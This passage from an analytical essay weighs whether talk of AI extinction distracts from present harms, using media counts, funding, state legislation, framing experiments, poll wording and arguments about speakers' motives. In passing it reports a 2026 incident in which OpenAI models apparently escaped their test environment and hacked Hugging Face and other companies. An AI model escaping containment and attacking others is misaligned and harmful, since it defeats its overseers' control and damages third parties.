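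Ratings are also a lenient measure of concern, because respondents can give everything nine out of ten without having to prioritize as an editor does when filling a front page. Studies 1 and 2 did ask people to rank outcomes, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read the evidence in much the same way. They think it counts against the individual form but leaves open what happens to the news agenda, funding and regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, went further when the study came out. He said he had been wrong about it, and that the institutional form hadn't held up either. (He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.)

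### Newspaper space

If extinction dominated news coverage of AI, it should appear often among the harms that articles describe. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to categorize the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories.

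| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

The method is less precise than the decimals suggest, since a manual check found that the model had put about 15% of a sample of harms in a plainly wrong category. But the gap is large. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, about seven articles in a hundred would have been lost. The loss could have been larger on front pages, where space is scarcer, but the study doesn't measure prominence.

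Critics who worry about data centres have stronger grounds for complaint, since existential risk received nearly four times as much coverage as environmental harm in these figures. Right-leaning outlets gave existential risk the most space (9.1% of articles, against 6.8% on the left) and environmental harm the least (0.7% against 2.4%). Talk of extinction displacing environmental concerns would produce that pattern, but so would the usual partisan differences over the environment. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found a similar split among American outlets. When they wrote about failures of AI safety, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets tended to describe the annihilation of humankind.

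A snapshot can't show whether one subject is pushing out another. For that, somebody has to watch both over time. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, did this on a small scale with 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential ones, and 32 as neither. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces on both kinds of risk became more frequent, and those on short-term risks increased most. (One of the study's authors had written one of the pieces, under a headline saying that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. A colleague classified it.)

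If talk of extinction crowded out present harms, coverage of those harms should have shrunk, but it grew. ChatGPT complicates the comparison because it gave columnists new present harms to write about as well as new reasons to fear the future. Coverage of present harms might have grown even faster without competition from talk of extinction.

More recent work on the press is mixed. *Disappointment or hype* (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reported that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in the three newspapers it studied. These findings are compatible, since an article about job losses can also compare AI to nuclear weapons.

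The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a running count of AI incidents and hazards in the news. Reported incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Growth in other AI coverage, such as product launches and share sales, could also lower that share without any distraction from present harms. The count also combines harms that have already happened with warnings about future AI, which it lists as hazards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) provides better material for a test because it divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each one separately. Some themes rose and others declined.

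### Money

One large gift to a group concerned with existential risk came before the surge of extinction talk in 2023, so that talk can't have caused it. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave more than $600 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites the money but dates it to 2024, when the press reported it.

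A claim of diversion also requires evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Buterin might instead have supported medical research or kept the coins. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI is a better place to look for diversion, because any money it gives to one cause is unavailable for others.

The Ford Foundation is a major funder of work on present harms. In 2021 it gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $115,000 a year to over $440,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work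 on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms.

These cases make a collapse in funding unlikely, at least in 2023. They don't rule out a gradual decline, since foundations take a long time to change their priorities and two grantees are too few to generalize from. Talk of extinction may even have helped, by convincing funders who disliked it that work on present harms needed money.

### Legislators' time

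The best example for the institutional form of the claim is probably the AI safety summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with effects on society, such as those on elections and equality. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do it, but organisers who had been distracted from present harms would give the same explanation.

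In American states, by contrast, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in none of them, but in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13% or 16% of the reports (the paper gives both figures).

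Those reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to present harms. On the researchers' scale for depth of discussion, benefits to government services scored 83% of the maximum and risks 58%. The reports mentioned no risks in agriculture. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. For critics asking what draws attention away from present harms in state capitals, the promotion of AI's benefits is probably a better place to start than talk of extinction.

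State legislation also suggests that talk of extinction has not drawn attention away from present harms. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws enacted by 1 July. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Illinois became only the third state to pass a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, after California and New York. In the same year, legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes more scrutiny of frontier models and more bills on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing, so attention to catastrophic risks and to present harms grew together.

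In 2024, for example, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but within about a month he also signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them on deepfakes.

Counting AI laws can make protection look stronger than it is. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) reports that only 26 of the 136 AI-related bills enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. People harmed by AI may well lack legal protection. But President Trump's order at the end of 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, is a more obvious obstacle to that protection than Hinton's warnings about extinction.

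The hypothesis is more plausible for Congress now than it was in 2024. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that the bill Senator Sanders was planning with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced research and permanently ban superintelligent AI. The bill will take up time that Congress could have spent on facial recognition, though Congress might not have used the time that way, since it had done little about facial recognition before.

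Even proof that talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms wouldn't show that anyone had made a mistake. People who call extinction a distraction assume that it deserves less attention than it gets. If Hinton is right about the danger, a legislature that moved ten hours from deepfakes to loss of control would have improved its priorities. People who fear extinction sometimes make the reverse complaint, that arguments about bias use up the time left to prevent a catastrophe, and they need evidence of displacement just as much.

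### How to find out

Much of the evidence needed to test this claim is public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, which covered journalism as well as general rules for AI. All of these hearings have transcripts or recordings. Researchers could measure how much time each hearing spent on each kind of harm, then compare the months before and after a surge in extinction coverage. They could make the same comparison for grants, using foundations' published lists.

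To tell whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, researchers would have to count hours as well as shares. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours on present harms and 2 on extinction in the quarter before a surge in talk of extinction, and 9 and 6 in the quarter after. The share for present harms drops from 83% to 60%, but the committee has cut only one hour from them. The other three hours added for extinction came from elsewhere, perhaps from farm policy. If similar committees that paid no attention to the surge also went from 10 hours to 9 on present harms, the surge probably didn't displace any work on them.

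The choice of surge also matters. The July 2026 incidents make a poor test because an AI agent that hacks a company is both a present harm and a warning of worse to come, so it should raise attention to both. Phillips connects those incidents to the Sanders and Casar bill, which was announced before Coxon resigned. Coxon's post is a better test because it revealed no new harm and Coxon chose the day it came out. But Amodei's essay followed within four days, which leaves only a short period for measuring the effect of the post alone.

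Researchers could run an experiment instead of waiting for the right kind of surge. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in one. Groups of outlets ran stories on an agreed subject in randomly chosen weeks, and public discussion of that subject on social media rose. A similar group could publish stories about extinction in randomly chosen weeks while researchers tracked what else the outlets ran, what their readers discussed, and whether state legislators asked fewer questions about present harms.

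## How far framing changes support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's fears about AI rather than their support for regulation. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the alarm of September 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. In it, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said too little. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the overall share saying too little was 68% in June and July, a rise within the margin of error. The share was 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans.

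Republicans' answers about AI are unusual because they differ from their views on regulating business in general. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that 61% of Republicans worried more about the government regulating business too much than too little, but 62% worried more about it regulating AI too little than too much.

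With support this high, a frame has little room to raise it. If one frame persuades a tenth of the people who don't say "too little", support rises 3.2 points from 68%. If an opposing frame persuades a tenth of those who do, support falls 6.8 points from the same starting level. The two frames are equally persuasive, but the one against regulation appears about twice as powerful because there are about twice as many people for it to persuade.

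But "too little" regulation is easy to agree with, because someone who wants one law on deepfakes gives the same answer as someone who wants to ban superintelligence. Fox News (2026) found in May that voters largely agreed that AI needs regulation but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Framing can probably affect which rules people want, and how much they care, more than whether they want any.

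### What the experiments found

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), by Bingaman and colleagues, reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey. Participants saw AI framed either as a Pandora's box or as social progress. Those who read the progress frame were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the text. The experiment shows that framing could change attitudes to AI before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot. However, it measured support for AI, which is not quite the opposite of support for regulating it.

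The largest experiment asked about government action directly. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, with money from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some read nothing. The others read one of three statements by an imaginary politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
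- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and combined both sets of predictions and promises.

All participants then answered yes or no to whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among those who had read no statement, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

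The number of people left to persuade can't explain this pattern. The pessimistic statement had only 36% of people left to persuade, and its net gain was equal to nearly a fifth of them. The optimistic statement had 64% left, and its net gain was equal to about one in 25 of them. Bad news about jobs may be more persuasive. Another possible reason is the wording of the question, because a reader who wanted the government to subsidise AI, as the optimistic politician promised, could also answer yes to "intervene".

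Karpf expected readers of Amodei's essay to find in it whatever they already believed. Battiston and colleagues, by contrast, found that the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic. The effects did not differ significantly by ideology or country. One possible reason for the contrast is that people hold their views on AI and jobs less firmly than their views on Amodei.

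These effects probably overstate what a politician's speech would do outside a survey, where nobody checks that people have understood it. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and about four in ten made at least one mistake.

Support for particular policies changed less clearly. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies. Reading about AI seems to have had some effect, whichever side the politician took.

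*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, tested a positive and a negative message about AI's effect on energy use. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Half the readers of each message were told it came from a scientist and half were told it came from the news, but the source made almost no difference.

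The messages changed beliefs much more than they changed support for regulation. Each row of the table uses a scale from −100 to +100.

| What people rated | Average with no message | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

A change of 5.4 on this scale is like going from 71 to 73.5 out of 100. This change is also less certain than the changes in belief. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054. The fall of 4.2 was not statistically significant on either test.

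People can come to think much worse of AI's environmental record without wanting much more regulation. Many participants already wanted stricter rules, and some may have doubted that rules would help. The messages contained facts new to many participants, so the experiment tested persuasion as well as framing, in Chong and Druckman's terms.

In a side result, people who read about energy savings in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the same scale. This gives some experimental support to Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about the word "AI".

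The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on framing, tested frames about bias. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so most participants had little or no experience of ChatGPT. Some read that AI is only as good as its data, others that it "echoes" the prejudices of society. Compared with a group that read nothing, the largest published difference was about 7%, in agreement that biased AI causes harm.

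FrameWorks also asked about support for specific policies, such as letting citizens sue AI companies, but it published only the effects on understanding. Its claim that a new issue frame can "dramatically affect public thinking and policy support" is therefore hard to accept for AI policy. FrameWorks tested 32 frames on at least five sets of questions each, which makes at least 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of 160 comparisons would look significant by chance even if no frame had any effect.

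FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners on how to calm fears of extinction. In interviews, people who worried that AI might take over seemed reassured after reading that AI finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. The institute counts this as correcting a misconception. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, so this description doesn't answer it. Anyone who objects when a company uses a weak argument to frighten the public should also object to using one to reassure people.

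These experiments covered jobs, electricity, bias and a general sense of danger. None tested whether reading about extinction changes support for regulation. Coxon and Amodei's warnings might have larger or smaller effects.

### Extinction or jobs

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk to the public about other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble connecting an AI takeover with their own lives. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work at the campaign agency Blue State and at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

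An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing from four messages the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

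This method is good at ranking messages because people can't give them all top marks, but it can't show whether any of them works. A message about jobs would rank above one about extinction whether the two led 10% and 8% of readers to sign a petition or only 0.2% and 0.1%. The study had no control group that read nothing, and it didn't measure support for a law before and after people read the messages.

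Three messages are also too few to judge a theme. One message, about an AI therapist who left the speaker doubting what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme scored around zero, the middle of the scale. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed out of concern for jobs and children will include audits and safety testing that also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that campaigns could instead end in symbolic measures such as content warnings. A law on chatbots for teenagers could easily fail to cover a company's most powerful internal model.

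Their test also took place before anyone could cite the Hugging Face incident. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious describes message tests it happened to be running as details of the incident emerged. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial to show their reaction to each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

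In July, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's models escaping their test environment and hacking others. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

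It makes sense to give an event more weight than an executive's opinion, especially when the executive sells the product. But this event alone doesn't establish a risk of extinction.

Focus groups can't show how large this effect was, or even that the incident caused it. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Focus groups are good for suggesting explanations that an experiment could test, and this experiment would be cheap to run. Several thousand people could read the same script with either the executives' warnings or the incident, chosen at random.

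Another result from the July groups makes the choice of frame look less important. Participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more willing to accept specific measures, so a campaigner might gain more with them by describing the rule than by describing the danger.

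### How the question shapes the answer

Pollsters also have to frame the issues they ask about, and their framing can have much larger effects than the framing in the experiments. The best example is federal preemption, where a national law blocks state laws. Several organisations polled Americans on it around the end of 2025, when Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI.

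TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, reported strong support for a national policy in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Demand Progress, polling in the same week, found a majority for letting states make their own laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preempting state laws, found the same in its *Poll* with YouGov. So did a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

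| Sponsor | Choice offered | National policy, or blocking states | Letting states act | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress | States "should not be allowed" or "should be allowed" to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose Congress using "a military spending bill" to block state regulation | 19% | 57% | 24% |
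| Tech Oversight Project | Prohibit state laws to spare companies a "patchwork", or allow them to meet "local needs" | 24% | 57% | 18% |

Every sponsor got the answer it wanted, but the sponsors need not have been dishonest, because their polls asked about different things. TechNet asked whether people would prefer one national policy or fifty state policies, and didn't mention taking power away from anyone. The Institute for Family Studies asked about using a military bill to block states from regulating AI, which some people may have opposed because they dislike unrelated additions to military bills.

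These results are compatible because many people apparently want the federal government to act and also want their state to be able to go further. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states, with a third unsure. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be able to add to a federal standard, 53% wanted a federal minimum that states could add to, and 34% wanted a single national standard with no additions. Respondents to TechNet's question couldn't express both preferences, and a reader who saw only the 71% could easily take it as support for preemption.

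TechNet also asked its question twice. In between, people answered a long series of questions about the drawbacks of state laws, including the danger of losing to China and the burden on startups. Only one sentence gave the case for state action. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet (2025) put the 75% in the headline of its press release. A pollster who asks one-sided questions between the two should report the first answer. Still, those questions moved the result by only four points, while offering different options reversed the majority.

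Opponents of preemption use loaded questions too. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% of voters agreed that Congress should not ban state regulation because a ban could weaken protections for children online. Voters who value those protections but also worry about fifty sets of rules would find it awkward to disagree.

Questions about safety standards have a similar problem. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that advocates AI regulation. Voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The standards explicitly covered bioweapons and loss of human control, while the other option left all responsibility to users. In a Demand Progress poll, 86% chose national standards over letting developers decide for themselves whether their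 models were safe.

Few of the serious critics of regulation would choose either alternative. Lind wants existing law, with modifications, and Sacks wants product liability. The AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with the strongest objection to them, but a fair test of Sacks's view would ask people to choose between requiring companies to pass safety tests before release and making them pay for any harm afterwards. Respondents might well prefer standards there too, but probably by less than 70 points.

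The institute asked about oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. When the only other option was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted a ban. When the other option was a data centre with safeguards, 38% did. A person can consistently hold both views if they would accept a regulated data centre but would rather have none than an unregulated one.

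Mentioning a cost also changes answers. Only 8% of Annenberg's respondents thought the government had regulated AI too much. But when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked about strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead, 33% called those rules the bigger risk, while 43% worried more about limited regulation. The samples and questions differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of mentioning China. Mentioning China also doesn't always produce a close result. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That poll offered "careful" development, which sounds sensible to almost everyone, rather than "strict government regulations," a phrase that reminds people of what they dislike about government.

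### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the first survey. The four groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. If the sample was split evenly, each group had about 750 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about five points. An effect as large as the original 6.7 points would probably have shown up, but one of two or three points could have been missed. By then, the American election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other political news to think about.

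The effect of a single statement, which fades within two months, is weak evidence of how people respond to a message they hear every week. Opinion can move quickly outside an experiment. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, and most of the same people answered both times. The share who wanted more regulation hardly changed over the same months. The rise in opposition can't be credited to framing, because nobody controlled what these people heard about data centres, and some may have been reacting to nearby construction or higher electricity bills. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would have to send people articles for months and compare them with others who received none.

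There is even less evidence about what people do. Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% of the sample did. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action without making people significantly more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment measured the effect of framing on intentions to sign, not on signing. The gap between 43% and 3% is also a reason to be careful with Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, which relies on people's guesses about what would make them act.

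The balanced statement comes closest to testing competing frames in these experiments. Its effect of 4.0 points was almost exactly the sum of the pessimistic effect (6.7) and the optimistic one (−2.6). People may add up what they hear, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could instead be averaging the two, which would give about 2. A single politician who sees both sides is also unlike a public argument, in which each speaker tries to discredit the other. Engagious did write an opposing script with promises about health and cheap food, but described its arguments as weak, so it was predictable that the script lost. None of these experiments had one speaker answer another, as President Trump answered Amodei in September.

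## When a speaker's motive is a reason to doubt the claim

People who dislike a claim about AI often answer it by pointing to what the speaker stands to gain. Stoller pointed to Anthropic's coming share sale, and Sacks pointed to a cartel. Philosophers call rejecting a claim on these grounds a circumstantial ad hominem. Textbooks usually treat it as a fallacy, and it often is one, since a safety rule could profit Anthropic and also benefit everyone else.

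A speaker's interest is sometimes relevant to judging a claim. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) point out in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* that an accusation of misconduct or a conflict of interest can bear on what a scientist claims. Similarly, a driver whose mechanic recommends a new gearbox is right to consider that the mechanic would earn money by fitting it.

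A speaker's motive is a reason to doubt a claim when the listener has to take the speaker's word for it. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind Sacks's argument that a fixed cost hurts small labs more than large ones, so its merit doesn't depend on who makes it. But when Sam Altman says that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he is partly describing models that the public has never used. Readers can't check that for themselves, so his interests are relevant to whether they should believe him.

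Many claims have some parts that can be confirmed independently and others that depend on the speaker's word. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it, so we can believe the attack happened without trusting OpenAI. But the account of what the models were trying to do relies on OpenAI's reading of its own records, and if OpenAI has a motive to slant that account, that is a good reason to ask for the records.

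Estimates of the chance of extinction rest almost entirely on the speaker's word. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and that people who quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, don't all mean the same catastrophe. A listener can examine a researcher's reasons for worrying, but has to trust the researcher's judgement for a figure such as 10%.

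### How far a warning should move a listener

Probability theory gives a rule for weighing testimony:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the speaker, and the posterior odds are the listener's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

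Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two people who might warn about it.

| | Speaker with a stake | Speaker without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warning if the danger is real | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of warning if it isn't | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 10 |
| Odds after the warning | 1.33 to 9 | 10 to 9 |
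| Probability after the warning | about 13% | about 53% |

A speaker with a stake is more likely than one without to warn about a real danger, but would probably give the same warning if the danger weren't real, so the warning is weak evidence of danger.

Still, 13% is more than 10%. A speaker's interest weakens their testimony but doesn't make the claim false. If the speaker is equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 10%. The listener could take the warning as evidence of safety only by thinking the speaker *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, which is a strange thing to believe about anyone. So even someone who thinks Anthropic would say anything for money can't conclude from its warnings that AI is safe, and should instead ignore them and look for other evidence.

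### What an accusation does to readers

Barnes and colleagues tested how people respond to such accusations in two experiments, one with 439 American college students and the other with 199 adults. Participants read scientific claims that were invented or unfamiliar, such as a claim by a Dr Martinez that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence attacking the research or the researcher, saying for instance that the study had no control group or that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. Participants then rated the claim itself on a six-point scale. The table shows how much each kind of attack lowered the rating.

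| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist has a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist's university has low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks all worked, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had no clear effect.

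These readers couldn't check the claims, so it was reasonable for them to become more doubtful when they heard about the money. The size of the change is harder to defend. Hearing about the money increased doubt about as much as hearing that the foot-powder study had no control group, even though a consultant's study might be perfectly sound and a study without a control group gives almost no reason to believe the claim.

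Questioning a speaker's motives is tempting in any public argument because it is easier to mention Amodei's shares, for example, than to find a real flaw in his forecast. The tactic also works against true claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine.

People seem to pay less attention to the motives of someone who *disputes* a claim. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 Australians. Each person read 16 short news items in which a scientist made a claim and another expert called it debatable. The second expert worked either in the relevant field or in another, and sometimes also had a stake, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

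In all three experiments, people believed the original claim less when the dissenter worked in a relevant field. Among students, for example, belief averaged 5.5 out of 10 when the dissenter's field was relevant and 6.2 when it wasn't. The dissenter's stake changed belief only among the students. The Australians trusted dissenters with a stake less than those without one (4.0 out of 10, against 5.0), but their belief in the original claim hardly changed.

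The two studies are compatible. In the first, readers were told explicitly that the person making the claim had a conflict of interest. In the second, the critic had the conflict, and readers had to spot it in a job title. If the same happens with AI, critics can easily make a company's warnings less credible by mentioning its profits, while a critic with money at stake may keep their credibility unless somebody points out the conflict. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company.

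### "The warnings are marketing"

Alexander gives three arguments against the theory that companies warn about AI to make money. Experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His first argument is the best because it avoids the question of motive. If enough people without a stake in the issue give the same warning, a listener can ignore everyone who has a stake.

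Much of the evidence comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Alexander cites the 2024 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the previous, larger one. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI more likely than bad ones.

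Forecasters with no particular connection to AI companies are worried too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, a threshold far short of extinction. The AI experts' median was 62%.

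Company leaders don't give especially high estimates of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Elon Musk, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a campaigner against superintelligence, is above 95%, and LeCun is below 0.01%. These numbers come from different places and don't all refer to the same event, but if company leaders were exaggerating the risk as marketing, their estimates would presumably be well above Hinton's.

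"Just as worried" is a little too strong, though. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the staff of leading labs about explosive growth, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. Amodei's case for slowing down depends partly on that possibility. Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and at least nine of those 20 either had never worked at a leading lab or had not been recruited as current or former lab staff.

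Alexander's second argument is that Amodei's concern long predates Anthropic's share sale. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he wasn't working in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Hedley's proposal looks a lot like Amodei's plan of September 2026, so Amodei can't have invented the idea for the share sale.

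Earlier warnings, however, were made with less knowledge of AI. Amodei had no AI company to promote in 2013, so his warning then is good evidence that he means what he says now. It is poor evidence about what today's models will do, because he had no modern AI system to study.

The third argument has some support from events. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026. It isn't clear that Anthropic's own warnings led to the order, but a company that keeps telling officials its products are dangerous risks having them restricted. Even so, companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and the argument doesn't rule out that warnings help a company that never planned to benefit from them.

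### Honest people who would say it anyway

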